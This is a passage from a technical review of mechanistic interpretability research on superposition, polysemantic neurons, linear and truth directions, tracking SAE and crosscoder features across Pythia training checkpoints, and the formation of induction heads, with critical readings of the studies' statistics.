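
Superposition may also affect how fast the loss falls. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies this in a teacher–student set-up, where one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. With superposition, the loss falls as a power law with an exponent near 1, so doubling the training time roughly halves the loss. The task is simplified, so this result doesn't establish that superposition speeds up the training of language models.

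### Two explanations of polysemantic neurons

The compressed layer $h$ has no special axes, so in that model it makes little sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues made the question meaningful by adding a ReLU to $h$. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron in the best networks represented one feature if the features were active on at least half of inputs. When the features were active on at most 4% of inputs, a pair of neurons represented each feature, and every neuron was polysemantic.

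*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) explains this as the best use of limited space. It calls a feature's share of a dimension its capacity $C_i$, which is the same quantity as $D_i$. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. The loss is lowest when each feature gets more capacity until the benefit of a little more falls to a threshold $\lambda$ common to all features. A feature gets no capacity if even the first bit would bring a benefit below $\lambda$. It gets a whole dimension to itself if the benefit of more capacity would still be above $\lambda$ at that point. Features between these two cases share dimensions.

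They solved this exactly for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$ with fewer neurons than features, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are independent and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their sparsity enters through $k$, the average of $x_i^4$, which is larger for rarer features. If $k$ is above 3, the best allocation is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

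with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. Suppose there are four features and two neurons, and each feature is active on 10% of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero. Then $k = 18$, and a threshold of $\lambda \approx 1.79$ uses up the budget:

| Importance | Capacity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Has its own dimension |
| 1 | 0.5 | Shares |
| 1 | 0.5 | Shares |
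| 0.1 | 0 | Ignored |

For features of this kind that are active more than 60% of the time, $k$ is below 3 and sharing dimensions never helps. Each increase in a feature's capacity then brings a larger benefit than the last, so the most important features take whole dimensions and the rest get none.

This account doesn't explain why features would share neurons in a network that has a dimension for every feature, but Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), found polysemantic neurons in such networks. They attribute the sharing to chance patterns in the random starting weights, which training then reinforces.

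A forum report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, sets out the mechanism in a network much like the one Elhage and colleagues used, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on activity. Let $W_{ik}$ be the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, the size of each non-zero weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = (1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda ,$$

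where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. The first term increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces them all at the same rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until one neuron represents the feature alone. This is usually the neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

With $m$ neurons, two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting with the same favourite. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one feature loses its place there. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output separates the two features, so nothing pushes them apart and the neuron ends up representing both. For $n$ features, the expected number of shared neurons is about

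$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons, and still about 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed fairly well with the formula. The conference version adds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

The training data never contained two features at once, so accidental polysemanticity was unusually harmless. A commenter on the forum report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that an experiment should vary how often they do.

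Widening the network can distinguish the two explanations. If neurons are polysemantic only because there are too few of them, features should stop sharing neurons once there are as many neurons as features. If the sharing is accidental, it should fall only in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons, and some should remain until $m$ approaches the square of the number of features. The results are easier to interpret in a toy network than in a language model, where nobody knows the number of features and a wider model may also learn more of them, which would keep neurons scarce.

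Training from several random seeds is a weaker test. If the pairings are accidental, they should change from seed to seed. Under the capacity account, they should be more consistent when features are correlated, since Elhage and colleagues found that correlations strongly influence which features share space. But if the features are independent and equally important, pairings would be random under the capacity account too, so the test could not distinguish the two explanations.

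The two causes can also operate together, and a list of what a neuron responds to is not enough to distinguish them. Shi and colleagues point out that such a list doesn't show how many features the layer holds or the angles between them. To establish that a layer with $m$ dimensions stores more than $m$ features, one has to recover more than $m$ of them with a stated decoder.

### Why a feature might be a direction

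The toy models can't explain why features are directions, because each feature's direction is built in as a column of $W$. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) look to next-token prediction for an explanation. They assume that text reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts. A context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open, and the next token determines them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but leaves open whether it is "king" or "queen".

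A language model computes a token's logit as the dot product of its final vector for the context, $h$, with a vector $U_t$ for the token. The log-odds between two tokens are therefore

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (U_{\text{queen}} - U_{\text{king}}).$$

Suppose gender is independent of all other concepts. Then the log-odds of "queen" over "king" should equal those of "woman" over "man" in any context that leaves gender open. The differences $U_{\text{queen}} - U_{\text{king}}$ and $U_{\text{woman}} - U_{\text{man}}$ must therefore have the same dot product with the vector $h$ for every such context, so they are the same vector apart from any component orthogonal to all of these $h$.

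Real concepts are seldom independent, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Take one context that settles that the next word is female, with final vector $h_F$, and one that settles that it is male, with $h_M$. The model should give the wrong word a probability of zero in each, but it can only approach zero by making the logits differ more and more. For a pair of words with difference vector $v$, this part of the loss has the form

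$$e^{-h_F \cdot v} + e^{h_M \cdot v}.$$

If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent on such a loss is known to turn $v$ towards the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on $h_F$ and $h_M$, so the difference between "queen" and "king" turns towards it, as does the difference between "woman" and "man". If the context vectors are trained too, from suitable starting values, the word differences also line up with $h_F - h_M$.

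In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, the difference vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. The evidence from a real model, LLaMA-2-7B, is weaker. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with differences between matching tokens than with differences for unrelated concepts, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. The argument also concerns only the vectors at the very end of the network, so it gives no direct reason for features to be directions in the middle layers, where researchers often fit SAEs.

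### How a direction for truth could arise

Truth is a harder case than gender, because no particular word marks a statement as true. Linear probes can still separate true statements from false ones in many language models. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that models learn the distinction because false statements tend to occur near each other, so recognising one can help a model predict the next.

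The evidence comes from news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were scattered at random. This is weak support, since an article can accurately report that something didn't happen.

The main experiments use four-token sequences, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability $\rho$ both cities are correct, and otherwise both are random. Knowing whether the first pair is correct therefore improves the prediction of the last token. With many possible cities, the improvement is 1 bit when $\rho = 0.5$ and about 0.08 bits when $\rho = 0.99$.

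The simplest model has one layer, in which attention averages the earlier tokens' vectors after multiplying them by a matrix $M$. It adds the result to the current token's vector and rescales the total to a fixed length. Let $E_t$ be a token's starting vector and $U_t$ its output vector, all of them perpendicular. In a version without position information, three large gradient steps are enough to produce the truth signal:

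1. The first step trains the prediction of "Paris" from "France". It makes $M$ turn $E_{\text{France}}$ into $U_{\text{Paris}}$, so the model has memorised the fact.
2. The second step trains the same prediction and makes $M$ also subtract $E_{\text{France}}$. Because the total length is fixed, removing the country's own vector leaves a larger share for the answer.
3. The third step trains the prediction of "Tokyo" from everything before it. What $M$ produced for "France" is now a distraction, and "Paris" can cancel it. $M$ therefore learns to turn $E_{\text{Paris}}$ into $E_{\text{France}} - U_{\text{Paris}}$.

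Suppose all these contributions have a size of 1. The contributions from a true pair cancel completely:

$$(-E_{\text{France}} + U_{\text{Paris}}) + (E_{\text{France}} - U_{\text{Paris}}) = 0 .$$

For "France, Rome", they leave

$$-E_{\text{France}} + U_{\text{Paris}} + E_{\text{Italy}} - U_{\text{Rome}},$$

which has a length of 2. After rescaling, the rest of the vector is larger when the first pair was true, so the model predicts "Tokyo" more confidently. The rescaling also makes the truth readable along a single direction. Without it, the team proves, no linear classifier can separate true from false pairs at the second token.

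When the researchers trained all the weights of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of sequences true, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. A linear classifier could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer after a false pair. The model recalled facts well before the truth direction appeared, so its recall can't depend on that direction. When every training sequence was true, no such direction appeared, although the three-step analysis predicts one even then. The researchers found that a model that can also learn where to attend may ignore the first pair.

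Small transformers with up to nine layers showed the same two phases on sentences about real facts, such as where people work. The training data again paired true statements with true ones and false with false, so these runs test the mechanism, not whether ordinary text contains the pairing it requires.

In the pretrained Llama 3 8B, the correct ending of a sentence was about 4.5 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to make the correct ending more likely again. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit a model that only imitates the pattern in its prompt, and neither shows how the direction arose during training. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several possibilities. They also treat the most frequent answer in the training data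 as the true one, so a widely repeated error would count as true.

### Known, independent and sparse features

All these studies start from features that the researchers already know, so Elhage and colleagues could see which features the network had dropped, and the forum report could count collisions. Researchers studying a language model have no list of its features to start from.

The results make different assumptions about how features occur together. The capacity formula and the simpler of the two arguments by Jiang and colleagues require features to be independent, while the collision formula assumes that no two features ever occur together. The truth direction depends on correlation, because a model would gain nothing by tracking the truth of one statement if it gave no information about the next. Real text contains independent, mutually exclusive and correlated features, so none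 of the formulas should be expected to hold for every feature of a language model.

Superposition depends on sparsity, but the argument that concepts become directions doesn't assume it. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, each concept had a 30–70% chance of being present, far too often for the toy model to benefit much from making features share dimensions, and the main runs gave the network as many dimensions as concepts. Runs with fewer dimensions still produced reasonably linear representations. Those runs come closest to combining the two lines of work, since a language model is thought to learn its directions and put them in superposition at the same time.

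## Following features through the training of language models

In a toy network, a researcher can follow a feature through training by watching one column of $W$, because column 7 always stores feature 7. Language models have no such columns, and although anyone can fit an SAE to each of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, latent 7 of one SAE doesn't correspond to latent 7 of the next. Even two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose fitted to the same activations from different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. If a researcher had mistaken those for SAEs from successive checkpoints, the other 58% would have looked like features disappearing and forming, although the network hadn't changed.

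Researchers have tried three ways of linking latents across checkpoints:

| Method | What links the latents | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Start each SAE from the previous one | Their position in the dictionary | A latent keeps its identity while training adjusts it |
| Fit one crosscoder to all the checkpoints | A single shared activity | A feature is active on the same text throughout |
| Fit separate SAEs and match them afterwards | Correlated activity | A latent without a match is new |

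### Starting from the previous dictionary

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, fitted an SAE to the first checkpoint, then started each later checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous one. The later SAEs needed less than a twentieth as many training steps as the first. The method relies on activations changing slowly. If a change of size $\delta$ in the weights moves an activation vector by at most $L\delta$, and the gradient's length is at most $G$, then one training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the vector by at most $\eta L G$. This bound covers only a single step, and Pythia's checkpoints are about 930 steps apart on average.

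The team distinguishes token-level latents, which are active mainly on one token such as "century", from concept-level latents, which are active on related tokens such as "authentication" and "getRole()". In a sample of 256 latents from Pythia-410M, some kept the same token throughout training, some went from noise to a coherent meaning, and some switched from one meaning to another. The switches are ambiguous because the latent keeps the same position in the dictionary whether the network put a direction to a new use or the SAE reassigned a spare latent.

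Their measure of how features form mostly avoids this problem. They take the 25 tokens in context on which a latent of the final SAE is most active, run the same text through an earlier checkpoint $t$, and average the cosine similarity between every pair of activation vectors. They then subtract the average for random tokens:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{top 25 for latent } i) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{random tokens}).$$

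When they compute $M_i$ on the activations themselves, the dictionary is used only to choose the text, so a rise in $M_i$ has to come from the network. For token-level latents, $M_i$ was typically high from the start, which fits the "trainers" latent that Heap and colleagues found in an untrained network. For concept-level latents, it started lower and rose gradually, which is good evidence that the network learned to group those passages together. The method can't detect features that the network learned and later lost, because the text is chosen using the final SAE.

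### One crosscoder for 32 checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted a single crosscoder to 32 Pythia checkpoints at once. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation vector for token $x$ at checkpoint $\theta$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta ,$$

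where $\sigma$ sets weak activity to zero. Each latent has one activity for the token but a separate decoder direction for every checkpoint. The sparsity penalty grows with the length of that direction, so training shrinks it at checkpoints where the latent doesn't help with reconstruction. Its length can therefore serve as a measure of how strongly a feature is present.

The team studied the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B and found two main kinds of latent. Some existed in the randomly initialized network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000. Directions from before and after that step were nearly perpendicular, and the directions changed more slowly later. Most of the latents that formed during training lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a latent that forms at step 1,000,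 since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come at or after that step.

Latents that depend on the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which respond when a token recurs and help the model repeat what followed it the first time, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This fits a general but loose trend from simple to complex latents. Claude Sonnet 4's complexity ratings of 100 latents had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which each latent peaked, which accounts for about 10% of the variation.

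To check that decoder length measures a feature's presence at a checkpoint, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations separately to predict when each latent was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder length, so latents with longer decoder vectors at a checkpoint do tend to be easier to predict from that checkpoint's activations. This is one of the better checks in these studies because the probes don't depend on the decoder.

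However, the probes take their labels from the shared activity, and this is the crosscoder's main weakness. If the network first has a feature for Paris and later widens it to all French cities, the crosscoder needs either one compromise latent or two latents, one of which seems to disappear as the other appears. A threshold can turn off a latent at checkpoints where its direction is short, but the crosscoder can't otherwise show a change in what a feature responds to.

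### From word endings to grammatical categories

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used only two or three checkpoints per crosscoder and asked when each latent begins to matter for a task. They studied the middle layer of three models with about a billion weights each, and chose checkpoints around rapid changes in accuracy or activations:

| Model | Training tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints |
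|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The task was subject–verb agreement. Pythia's accuracy on it rose from about 50%, which is guessing, to over 90% between the 128-million and 4-billion checkpoints. For each latent, the team estimated the effect of setting it to zero on the gap between the log-probabilities of the wrong and right verbs. If $\text{IE}_c$ is this effect at checkpoint $c$, the relative indirect effect is

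$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_k |\text{IE}_k|},$$

or the checkpoint's share of the latent's total effect. These are some of the latents from Pythia:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
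| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Newlines | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

Latents for particular words and endings tend to matter early, and latents for grammatical categories later. The newline latents are exceptions, but the trend is more credible because the team wrote the descriptions without seeing the scores. During training, BLOOM moved from latents for single languages towards latents shared across languages. By the last checkpoint, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese had more of their most important latents in common. Hindi shared fewer, and most of the ones it did share responded to punctuation or brackets.

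RelIE is computed from gradients, so the team compared it with actual ablations of the ten most important latents for each task. Its average rank correlations with the ablation results were about 0.95, while those for a latent's share of decoder length were lower (0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo). But RelIE is a ratio of absolute values, so it leaves out the size and sign of the effect. A latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the other scores 0.5 for each. RelIE can also rise because later layers have started to use an existing latent, so it shows when a feature is used rather than when it formed.

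### About fifty latents that persist

The third method appears in Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They studied four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Their procedure was:

1. Fit a separate TopK SAE to each layer at each checkpoint, with 32 latents active at a time.
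2. Count a latent as alive if it is active on at least 0.5% of 20,000 test tokens.
3. Pair the latents of successive checkpoints one to one so that the total correlation between their activities is as high as possible, and keep pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.
4. Treat an unpaired latent as a birth if it is at the later checkpoint and as a death if it is at the earlier one.
5. Call a chain of pairs persistent if it covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

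This gave 51 persistent latents in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Stecher and colleagues call them a scaffold that forms early, supports much of the model's computation and organises the features that form later.

To test the claim about load, they removed all the persistent latents at once, across layers, and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss. One comparison group consisted of broad latents, whose activity covers that of at least ten others, that had not persisted. The other consisted of narrow latents, which cover no others, matched for layer and for how often they are active. These are the costs in nats, with 95% intervals:

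| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for the persistent and non-persistent broad latents overlap from 0.51 to 0.90. The two groups could still differ, but the study reports no interval for the difference itself. Its reported "∼91×" gap between persistent and narrow latents is meaningless because the narrow latents' effect is indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model, the persistent latents clearly had the largest effect, but the narrow latents had a larger effect than the non-persistent broad ones, so breadth without persistence gave no advantage.

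A breakdown in the appendix is stronger evidence against the idea of a scaffold. Nineteen of the 51 persistent latents in Pythia-160M had low-confidence descriptions or looked like artefacts. Many responded to replacement characters from faulty text encoding, fragments of Chinese characters or HTML separators. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the other 32, which include the latents for discourse and word forms, raised it by 0.001. These figures contradict the study's claim that its result holds without the first group. They suggest that a few latents for awkward tokens matter a great deal, while the readable ones, as a group, hardly matter.

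### How early persistence is predictable

By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 persistent latents in the smaller model and 29 of the 49 in the larger one already existed. This is partly because of the definition, which requires a latent to be present in at least four of the last six checkpoints and so excludes any that first appear after step 40,000. The team also notes that requiring all six leaves 37 latents in the smaller model, all present at step 1,000. They have to be, since step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

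The team then tried to predict persistence from a latent's activity at step 1,000. A logistic regression on six properties had an AUC of 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen persistent latent above a randomly chosen non-persistent one. But only 37 of the 3,198 latents alive in the smaller model at step 1,000 were persistent, and when so few are, a predictor with a good AUC can still make poor predictions. Of the 37 latents it ranked highest, 4 were persistent. That is about nine times as many as chance would give, but finding 17 of the 37 persistent latents would require flagging 370.

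The strongest predictor was how varied a latent's activity was across tokens, but this may be because latents active on many tokens are easier to track. If a latent is active on only 100 of the 20,000 test tokens, a few changes can push its correlation below 0.5. A latent active on thousands of them has a steadier correlation, so it could look more persistent even if the underlying feature is no more stable.

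Some of the study's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports that 43% of the most broadly active quarter of latents at step 1,000 survived to the end in the smaller model. A quarter of 3,198 is about 800, which implies roughly 340 survivors, yet only 37 latents persisted through all six checkpoints. A note to one table suggests that persistent latents also had to be broad, which might explain the difference, but the formal definition doesn't include this requirement. The study also reports an AUC of 0.76 for predicting persistence in layer 11 of the smaller model, but AUC is undefined for that layer because it had no persistent latents.

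Layer 11 also complicates the claim that the scaffold organises later features. The share of alive latents reachable from the persistent ones, by following links from broader activity to narrower, rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. More than half of that rise came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the share went from 45% to 62%. But the number of reachable latents hardly changed over those steps, from 1,396 to 1,415. The share rose because the total number of alive latents fell by 820, with layer 11 alone losing 573.

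The team trained each SAE for only 4,000 steps on batches of 64, or 256,000 activation vectors, while Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens. The team also repeated the work with a larger training budget and with other seeds, and the number of persistent latents varied by at most 12% between seeds. The count therefore seems fairly stable, but two seeds could each give about 50 persistent latents without giving the same ones.

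### Firing patterns and directions

Stecher and colleagues report that a persistent latent's firing pattern (which tokens it is active on and how strongly) is already close to its final form at step 1,000. But its decoder direction at that step has almost nothing in common with the final direction, and approaches it over the rest of training. Replacing the persistent latents' decoder directions in the finished model with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the latents altogether.

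The comparison is uneven because they chose these latents for their stable firing patterns. Every link in a chain needed an activity correlation of at least 0.5, but there was no such requirement for directions. A latent with a stable direction but a changing firing pattern would have been excluded.

Directions can also change without any change in the features. Suppose that between two checkpoints every activation vector turns by the same rotation $Q$, so that $x$ becomes $Qx$, and later layers adjust to match. An SAE can follow by replacing $e$ and $d$ with $Qe$ and $Qd$. Each latent's activity stays the same, because

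$$(Qe) \cdot (Qx) = e \cdot x ,$$

but $d$ and $Qd$ can have almost any cosine similarity. To find out whether individual features have moved relative to one another, researchers have to fit the best common rotation and look at what remains.

The other two methods also support the finding that directions move late in training. Ge and colleagues found directions still turning slowly after step 1,000. Xu and colleagues report that directions drift even after the latents' meanings have stabilized, and become fully stable only late in training. Each SAE in that study inherits the previous one's directions, so the method should, if anything, understate the movement. The claim that firing patterns settle first rests mainly on the study that selected for them. A crosscoder can't test this claim because it gives each latent one firing pattern for all checkpoints.

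### The output layer develops too

Dating a feature by its effect on the output has a further difficulty, which He, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Read Out*. Training changes both the final vector $h$ and each token's output vector $U_t$, so the change in a token's logit has three parts:

$$\Delta(h \cdot U_t) = \Delta h \cdot U_t + h \cdot \Delta U_t + \Delta h \cdot \Delta U_t .$$

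A model may therefore start giving the right answer because $h$ has begun to encode it, or because training has changed the output vectors so that they can decode what $h$ already encoded.

The team followed the output vectors by fitting one shared dictionary to every token's vector at 32 checkpoints, using only the weights and no text. For comparison, they also fitted a separate SAE to each checkpoint. Reconstruction with a shared dictionary was nearly as good, used far fewer active latents, and kept the same index for each latent across checkpoints. Ge and colleagues had also found that a shared crosscoder did about as well as separate SAEs at each checkpoint. Sharing an index evidently worsens reconstruction only slightly, though good reconstruction doesn't prove that the index follows the same feature throughout.

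In three sizes of Pythia, the output vectors changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. In the largest, with 6.9 billion weights, a linear probe on $h$ classified the subject of a sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512. Using the model's own output vectors to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are" still gave chance accuracy, as did using those of every intermediate checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, combining vectors $h$ from step 256 with the output vectors from step 1,000, instead of those from step 256, lowered the next-token prediction loss by 1.50 nats.

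The team also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output vectors learned. Each fourfold increase in that learning rate halved the step at which the typical latent peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, while the final losses stayed within 0.06 nats. The team ran each setting only once, and the output vectors made up about 42% of the weights, a far larger share than in a large model. Still, the experiment shows that the output vectors' learning rate can change when latents peak.

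This affects how to read the results on subject–verb agreement. The Pythia checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens correspond to about steps 500 and 2,000, which fall before and after the period when the output vectors changed most. If a latent's effect grows between these checkpoints, the latent may already have been present at the first one, and its effect may have grown because the output vectors changed.

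### Births in the network and births in the dictionary

How long a latent seems to last can depend on which checkpoints the researcher includes. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed. In a dictionary fitted to the same training run, but only from step 256 onwards, 0.02% did. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since data that starts at step 256 can't show the rise of a latent that peaks earlier.

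In layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the number of alive latents fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, even though the model's loss kept improving. An SAE with ten times the training still found only 38 at the end. Measurements that don't involve an SAE point to a real change in the layer. The largest activation fell from 108 to 15, and the effective number of dimensions the activations spread over fell from 84 to 28, then to 13 by the end of training. Stecher and colleagues attribute the lost latents to their kind of SAE failing to fit the new geometry, so their disappearance is not evidence that the network forgot more than 500 features.

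For single latents, the matching method lacks a basic control: fitting two SAEs with different seeds to the same checkpoint and measuring the fraction of latents that fail to match. No feature can form between the two fits because the checkpoint is the same, so this fraction gives the rate of false births. The threshold for counting a feature as alive also needs a check. A feature that goes from being active on 0.4% of tokens to 0.6% would count as a birth, while one that is never active on more than 0.1% would not count at all, and most specific concepts must be that rare.

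A feature's birth is more credible when a measurement that doesn't depend on the dictionary changes at the same time. Probes on each checkpoint's own activations and the similarity measure $M_i$ can show that information about a concept was weak or missing earlier, but not that the network handled the concept as a unit or used it. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) study use separately in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* At each checkpoint, they look for a small weighted selection of components that can replace the full activations. In seven models, selections that preserved the network's output kept substantially less than selections that preserved the activations, and changed the predictions only slightly. A latent can therefore help a dictionary reconstruct a checkpoint's activations well before the output depends on that latent, if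 it ever does.

The evidence is better for when large changes happen than for when individual features form. The turn in directions around step 1,000 was found with a crosscoder, but the early change in the output vectors also appears in measures of the raw weights, where the largest movement comes in the interval ending at step 256 or 512. Those measures do not use a dictionary, so the choice of dictionary cannot have produced the movement.

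## Sudden changes in training and experiments that alter it

Large changes during training are easier to study when researchers know what is forming. The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" has just appeared again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "B".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate this with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name comes up again and the text has reached "urs", the model can predict "leys" in two attention steps:

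1. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, copies information from each token to the one after it. The first "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head looks for a token that carries this information. It finds the first "leys" and raises the logit for "leys".

The second step uses information from the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers. The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running the model on random tokens repeated in the same order. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", a model with induction heads predicts another "D" after "Mrs", and does worse on the first "Mrs Potter".

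### A jump in a narrow window

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a small bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

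The pattern recurred across dozens of models, so it's unlikely to be chance. But the two changes could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at once. Their large models also had only 15 checkpoints each, so two changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous.

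In small models with attention but no MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, but the team had no such ablations for its largest models. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a head in a finished model shows that the ability depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the training.

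### Making the head easier, or less useful

An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. Olsson and colleagues trained models with a "smeared key", which mixes each token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ converts to a weight between 0 and 1. Since the key now contains information about the previous token, the head no longer needs an earlier layer to supply it. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than usual. This is good evidence that the lack of a previous-token signal had held small models back. The team is more cautious about large models, which may also have other mechanisms.

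Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead changed the training incentive to copy. They trained two billion-weight models on the same text, but excluded from one model's loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the context, which was 31.7% of the tokens. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, and the altered model with 13.3%. A control model whose loss excluded the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so computing the loss on fewer tokens doesn't explain the gap.

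They then tried 34 tasks whose answers the model can't copy from the examples by matching, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance. The team ran a second version that excluded prompts where this happened.

| Prompts | Ordinary model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
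| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Both models acquired this ability at about the same point in training, but the altered model did so without the sudden change in loss. The measure that Olsson and colleagues used depends mostly on copying. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only on tokens that copying could not predict, it did not jump even in the ordinary model.

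So induction heads may well account for most in-context learning when it is defined as a difference in loss, but much less of it when it is defined as the ability to pick up a task from examples. The experiment doesn't show that a model could learn such tasks with no induction heads at all, because the altered model had developed some weaker ones by the end of training. Its accuracy on random sequences was then 66% below the ordinary model's, so it still had about a third of that model's accuracy. The main comparison also used only one random seed.

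### Why the parts can be smooth and the whole sudden

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) asked why the induction head appears so abruptly. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the numbers are their labels. The right answer here is 0, but the labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find A's label earlier in the sequence. For a long time, the model guessed between the two labels in the sequence. Then its accuracy rose quickly from 50% to 99.99%.

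The team's explanation is that several parts have to work together, and each is almost useless without the others. A simplified version of their toy model has three numbers whose product should be 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2 .$$

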